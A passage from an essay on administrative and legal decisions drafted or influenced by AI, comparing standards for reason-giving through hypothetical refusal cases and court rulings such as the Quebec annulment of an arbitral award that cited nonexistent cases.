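People who want the stated reasons to report what produced the decision worry about cases like Leila's, in which the reasons given are lawful but hide a forbidden factor that influenced the decision.

Judge McMahon's ruling on the humanities grants comes close to this view, but she had more to rely on than ChatGPT's answers. According to Ascher, one of the two men from DOGE testified that it was right to cancel a documentary about the slave labour of Jewish women during the Holocaust because it focused on Jewish cultures and on women's voices, so his own explanation included the forbidden criterion. Leila has no such testimony, and the official who signed her letter may honestly believe that nationality played no part.

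Some European scholars want authorities to disclose more from the start. In *Evolving AI based automation*, Galetta and Hofmann (2023) argue that EU law should require detailed reasoning about the information and data behind an automated decision, since nobody can review the decision properly without it. Drawing on case law from Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, Iorio (2026) treats transparency about the algorithm as essential to safeguarding the legitimacy of a digital decision. A letter that explained only Leila's income gap would probably not meet either standard.

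Requiring the stated reasons to be the ones that actually produced the decision would, if applied literally, invalidate far too many decisions. An official might reject an application that she would have approved before lunch, and no court expects her to mention this in the decision letter. The US Supreme Court has said that unstated reasons alone are not enough to overturn a decision. A more workable requirement would rule out a hidden factor only if the law forbids it, or if the official would not have acted on the stated reason alone.

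Under this version, Leila's refusal was wrong, but it is less clear whether Mira's was. The statute does not forbid the office to consider addresses, and nobody knows whether the official would have refused Mira without seeing the score. Even an experiment that hid the score from some officials would not show what this official would have done with Mira's file.

The checked draft passes if the check was real, meaning that the official would have rejected the draft if the payslips had contradicted it. The facts in the letter then determined the outcome, even though a machine wrote the sentences.

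### A person must have done the reasoning

Pasquale (2025) argues in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* that good reasons for a decision are often not enough, and that a person should articulate them in response to the arguments of the people affected. He relies on *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a planned bridge near land that First Nations women considered sacred. A statute required the minister to consider representations about the site, but the minister used a summary. Justice Burchett held that a minister may have help finding out what the documents contain but must evaluate them himself. Justice Kiefel added that a minister who reads only a summary is considering someone else's view of the representations.

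Pasquale applies this to a plan in Nevada, where a Google AI system was to analyse hearing transcripts and evidence in disputes over unemployment benefits and recommend a result. A human referee would then sign or revise the ruling. The state expected to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. If the five minutes include the referee's review, a referee reading 250 words a minute could read about 1,250 words, which may be enough for the draft but not for the transcript of any substantial hearing. Mistakes might also be hard to correct, because a Nevada court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's.

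A common reply is that judges have always used clerks. Pasquale argues that this doesn't answer the objection, because a minister who adopted a clerk's view without forming his own would also have failed the test in *Tickner*. He also argues that a clerk has some experience of the world the case is about, whereas a language model only predicts text. This second argument is weaker, because a draft may be sound whatever produced it.

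He accepts that software may decide some cases without a human, such as issuing a fine when a camera has filmed a car passing a red light or handling applications for fishing licences, as long as people can appeal to a person within a reasonable time. He also concedes that a minister with more than 700 pages of submissions needs to read only the core arguments and the points that could decide the case.

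Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, asks whether law made by an AI that copied human reasoning perfectly would be law in the full sense. Meliniotis (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, considers whether English courts should enforce an AI system's ruling on a construction dispute if both sides had agreed to accept it. He argues that the real obstacle is that adjudication is a human practice of responsible judgment, not that the technology is currently weak.

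*The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2024) begins with a passage from Plato that helps explain why the process might matter even when the result is right. Of two equally skilled doctors, one persuades his patient to cooperate before treating him, and the other just treats him. Plato's speakers agree that the first is better. The comparison fits a refusal letter imperfectly, because the letter arrives after the decision. It fits best where the applicant can put her case before the decision and someone has to answer it.

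It is hard to prove that anyone thought through a decision. Pasquale cites the legal scholar Adam Samaha, who considered "thoughtfulness audits" of officials and doubted that auditors could define rubber-stamping clearly or verify it cheaply. Samaha also thinks rubber-stamping can sometimes be reasonable when officials have too much work.

Requiring a human to reason would not necessarily help Leila either, because a score that depended on her nationality can still anchor the judgment of an official who thinks hard about her file.

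### The institution must be able to defend the inference

Cofone argues that courts and agencies must still defend the reasoning behind their decisions when they use AI, though AI sometimes makes this harder. The Dutch civil servants who reviewed flagged benefit claims could not have defended the step from a family's characteristics to suspicion of fraud, because nobody had told them what that step was.

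Under this approach, it does not matter whether a person or a program drew the inference. The office can defend each step of the checked draft, from the payslips to the refusal, so the draft is acceptable. Leila's refusal is unacceptable because the office cannot defend treating the same gap as stable for one nationality and unstable for another.

Mira's addresses show how this differs from requiring an accurate letter. Suppose the office had written to her, "We refused you partly because you have moved four times in two years." The letter would be accurate, but the office would still have to show why moving makes an income unstable. Even if it had statistics linking the two, it would have to explain why it needed an indirect sign of her income when it already had her payslips.

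An institution could also put together a defence after the decision. If it commissions a study of addresses and income only after Mira sues, the study may be sound but cannot have been the basis for refusing her. A duty to defend inferences would therefore need a rule like the one in *Chenery* against relying on new grounds in court.

Two papers give other reasons to look beyond the model. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2026) argues that a model's statistical properties have at best an unclear connection to what happens to people, so its harms can be assessed only together with the organisation that uses it. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) distinguishes the fairness of a decision from the question of what entitles those who control the system to make it. An office might be able to defend every inference about Leila's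 income and still lack legal authority to score her.

### Invented authorities and a defensible result

The Mississippi order had several defects, so it is hard to tell how much the false passages mattered. The Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026) is a clearer example. The operator of a residence for adults claimed about $1.2 million from a Montreal health authority. Their agreement allowed 90 days to give notice of the dispute, but the operator gave notice nearly three years after the authority refused to pay. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim as late.

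The arbitrator's award relied on an article that nobody could find and on four rulings that do not exist. The reference numbers for three of the rulings led to unrelated cases. Everything he cited in support of his own legal reasoning was false. In April 2026 Justice Martin Sheehan annulled the award and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator.

Sheehan pointed out that Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a contract requiring notice of a claim within 120 days, so there was a sound reason available for dismissing the claim. Another arbitrator had decided the same question differently. But a Quebec court cannot annul an award just because the arbitrator got the law wrong, so the award would probably have survived if Jeanniot had written a bad argument himself. Sheehan annulled it because, in Sheehan's view, Jeanniot had delegated his authority to an AI tool and failed to check the result.

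Sheehan had no expert evidence about AI and inferred its use on the balance of probabilities. The inference is reasonable, but it does not prove that AI chose the outcome. Jeanniot could have decided that the claim was late and then asked a chatbot for supporting cases. Sheehan did not need to rule this out. He asked how serious the breach was, whether it damaged the integrity of the arbitration and how far it had affected the award. Because the false rulings were central to the reasoning, he thought it reasonable to believe that checking them might have led Jeanniot to reconsider. He concluded that the breach had probably affected the result.

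Removing the false passages and checking whether the argument still holds is a better test of a claim that they made no difference than asking their author. An argument with three real citations can lose a minor false one and remain intact, but if the false passage is the only support, the author's assurance means little. Sheehan accepted that a decision with minor errors or minimal AI use might survive, and that a court hearing an appeal or a judicial review might uphold one that was otherwise correct or reasonable.

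He also did not object to assistance as such. Decision-makers may use researchers, clerks, translators and notes from the parties' lawyers as long as they remain responsible for writing the reasons. Sheehan distinguished the Chinook cases on this ground, because the evidence in them showed that an officer had made the decision.

Administrative Law Matters' *You Couldn’t Make it Up* suggests that courts could build on the ruling by treating invented citations as a possible reason to lift the secrecy of deliberations and require the decision-maker to disclose the prompts. That would help in a case like Jeanniot's but not in Leila's, because her letter contains nothing false for a court to notice.

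### Where the answers part

| What the law should require | Checked draft | Nationality case | False passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons that justify | Acceptable | The letter may be adequate, but equality law can defeat the refusal | Acceptable if the true passages are enough |
| Operative reasons | Acceptable if the check could have changed the outcome | Unacceptable | Unacceptable if they influenced the result |
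| A human who reasoned | Disputed | Unacceptable if the official only adopted the output | Unacceptable if nobody considered the real law |
| A defensible inference | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Acceptable only if the rest can be defended without them |

None of these approaches would let an authority escape responsibility by blaming the software. Each also provides grounds, though different ones, for rejecting the decision to refuse Leila once someone has proved that her nationality affected it. In practice, they differ on who has to look for that proof. If the office's reasons only have to justify the decision, it can send an adequate letter and wait for Leila to discover the discrimination, but if it must be able to defend its inferences, it has to test the system before anyone complains.

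They disagree more deeply about the checked draft. An official who has compared the draft with the original documents knows what the applicant argued, which should meet the requirement in *Tickner*. Pasquale might still object that the official approved an answer instead of giving one. But the applicant seems to lose nothing if the official would have rejected a bad draft, and Sheehan's ruling leaves room for help with drafting. Anyone who thinks that law must come from people still faces Avery's question, which no amount of checking could answer.

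False passages are easier to deal with in practice than in theory, because someone else can decide the dispute afresh without anyone having to establish what was in the first decision-maker's mind. Both Sheehan and the Fifth Circuit in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch* sent the dispute to a new decision-maker.

### A standard no human meets

The main objection to looking beyond the stated reasons is that it holds AI to a standard that no person meets. Human officials also reach conclusions in ways they do not report, and some decide first and look for reasons afterwards. Slosser argues that humans and machines are both black boxes, and that the law has never required anyone to look inside the human one. If an official may follow a hunch and then sign a decision letter that gives sound reasons, it seems inconsistent to reject the same letter because she followed an AI system's score.

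The comparison is partly fair, but writing reasons can change a human decision. Sheehan cites the Court of Appeal's observation that people who try to justify a first impression often discover that it was wrong. An official who follows a hunch about Leila has to put it into words, and may then remember approving someone with the same gap last week. A model prompted to refuse everyone who scores above 70 will normally write the refusal, and the official loses that chance to notice a mistake.

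A model is also easier to test than an official. An auditor can change Leila's nationality, rerun the file and repeat this a hundred times. She can't do the same with an official, who would remember the first file. Researchers can give different officials matching files with different nationalities, but this measures the group, not the person who signed the letter. The law has tolerated hidden human motives partly because courts had no good way to examine them, and that excuse is weaker for software that an authority can rerun.

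A biased system can also affect more people than a biased official. An official who handles 1,000 applications a year and has a bias of 3.7 percentage points, the size of the religion effect in the loan experiment, changes about 37 outcomes on balance. A system with the same bias that determines 50,000 outcomes changes about 1,850. Officials differ, even though they can share a prejudice, so an applicant may get a more sympathetic one on appeal. If the same software handles the appeal, she may meet the same bias. On the other hand, an authority that finds a bias in one system may be able to correct it for everyone at once, which is harder with several hundred officials.

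Finally, writing out reasons used to take effort, so a long, specific letter was some evidence that a person had spent time on the file, even if it did not reveal what had persuaded her. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) describes a plan by the US Department of Transportation to draft federal regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's top lawyer reportedly expected a draft in no more than 20 minutes and said, "We want good enough." Regulations often run to hundreds of pages, and their length and detail used to suggest that experts had worked through the problem. If a draft takes only 20 minutes, its length and detail no longer suggest this. Similarly, a fluent paragraph about Leila's income no longer suggests that someone worked through her case.

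These differences justify requiring the authority to test its system for forbidden factors and keep the results where a court can see them. Letters need not all describe a model's computations, which would help few applicants. An authority should also compare how its officials treat similar files, since it usually has the records to do so. Leila's letter could remain short and discuss only her income, provided the office had checked that it treats the same gap the same way for everyone.
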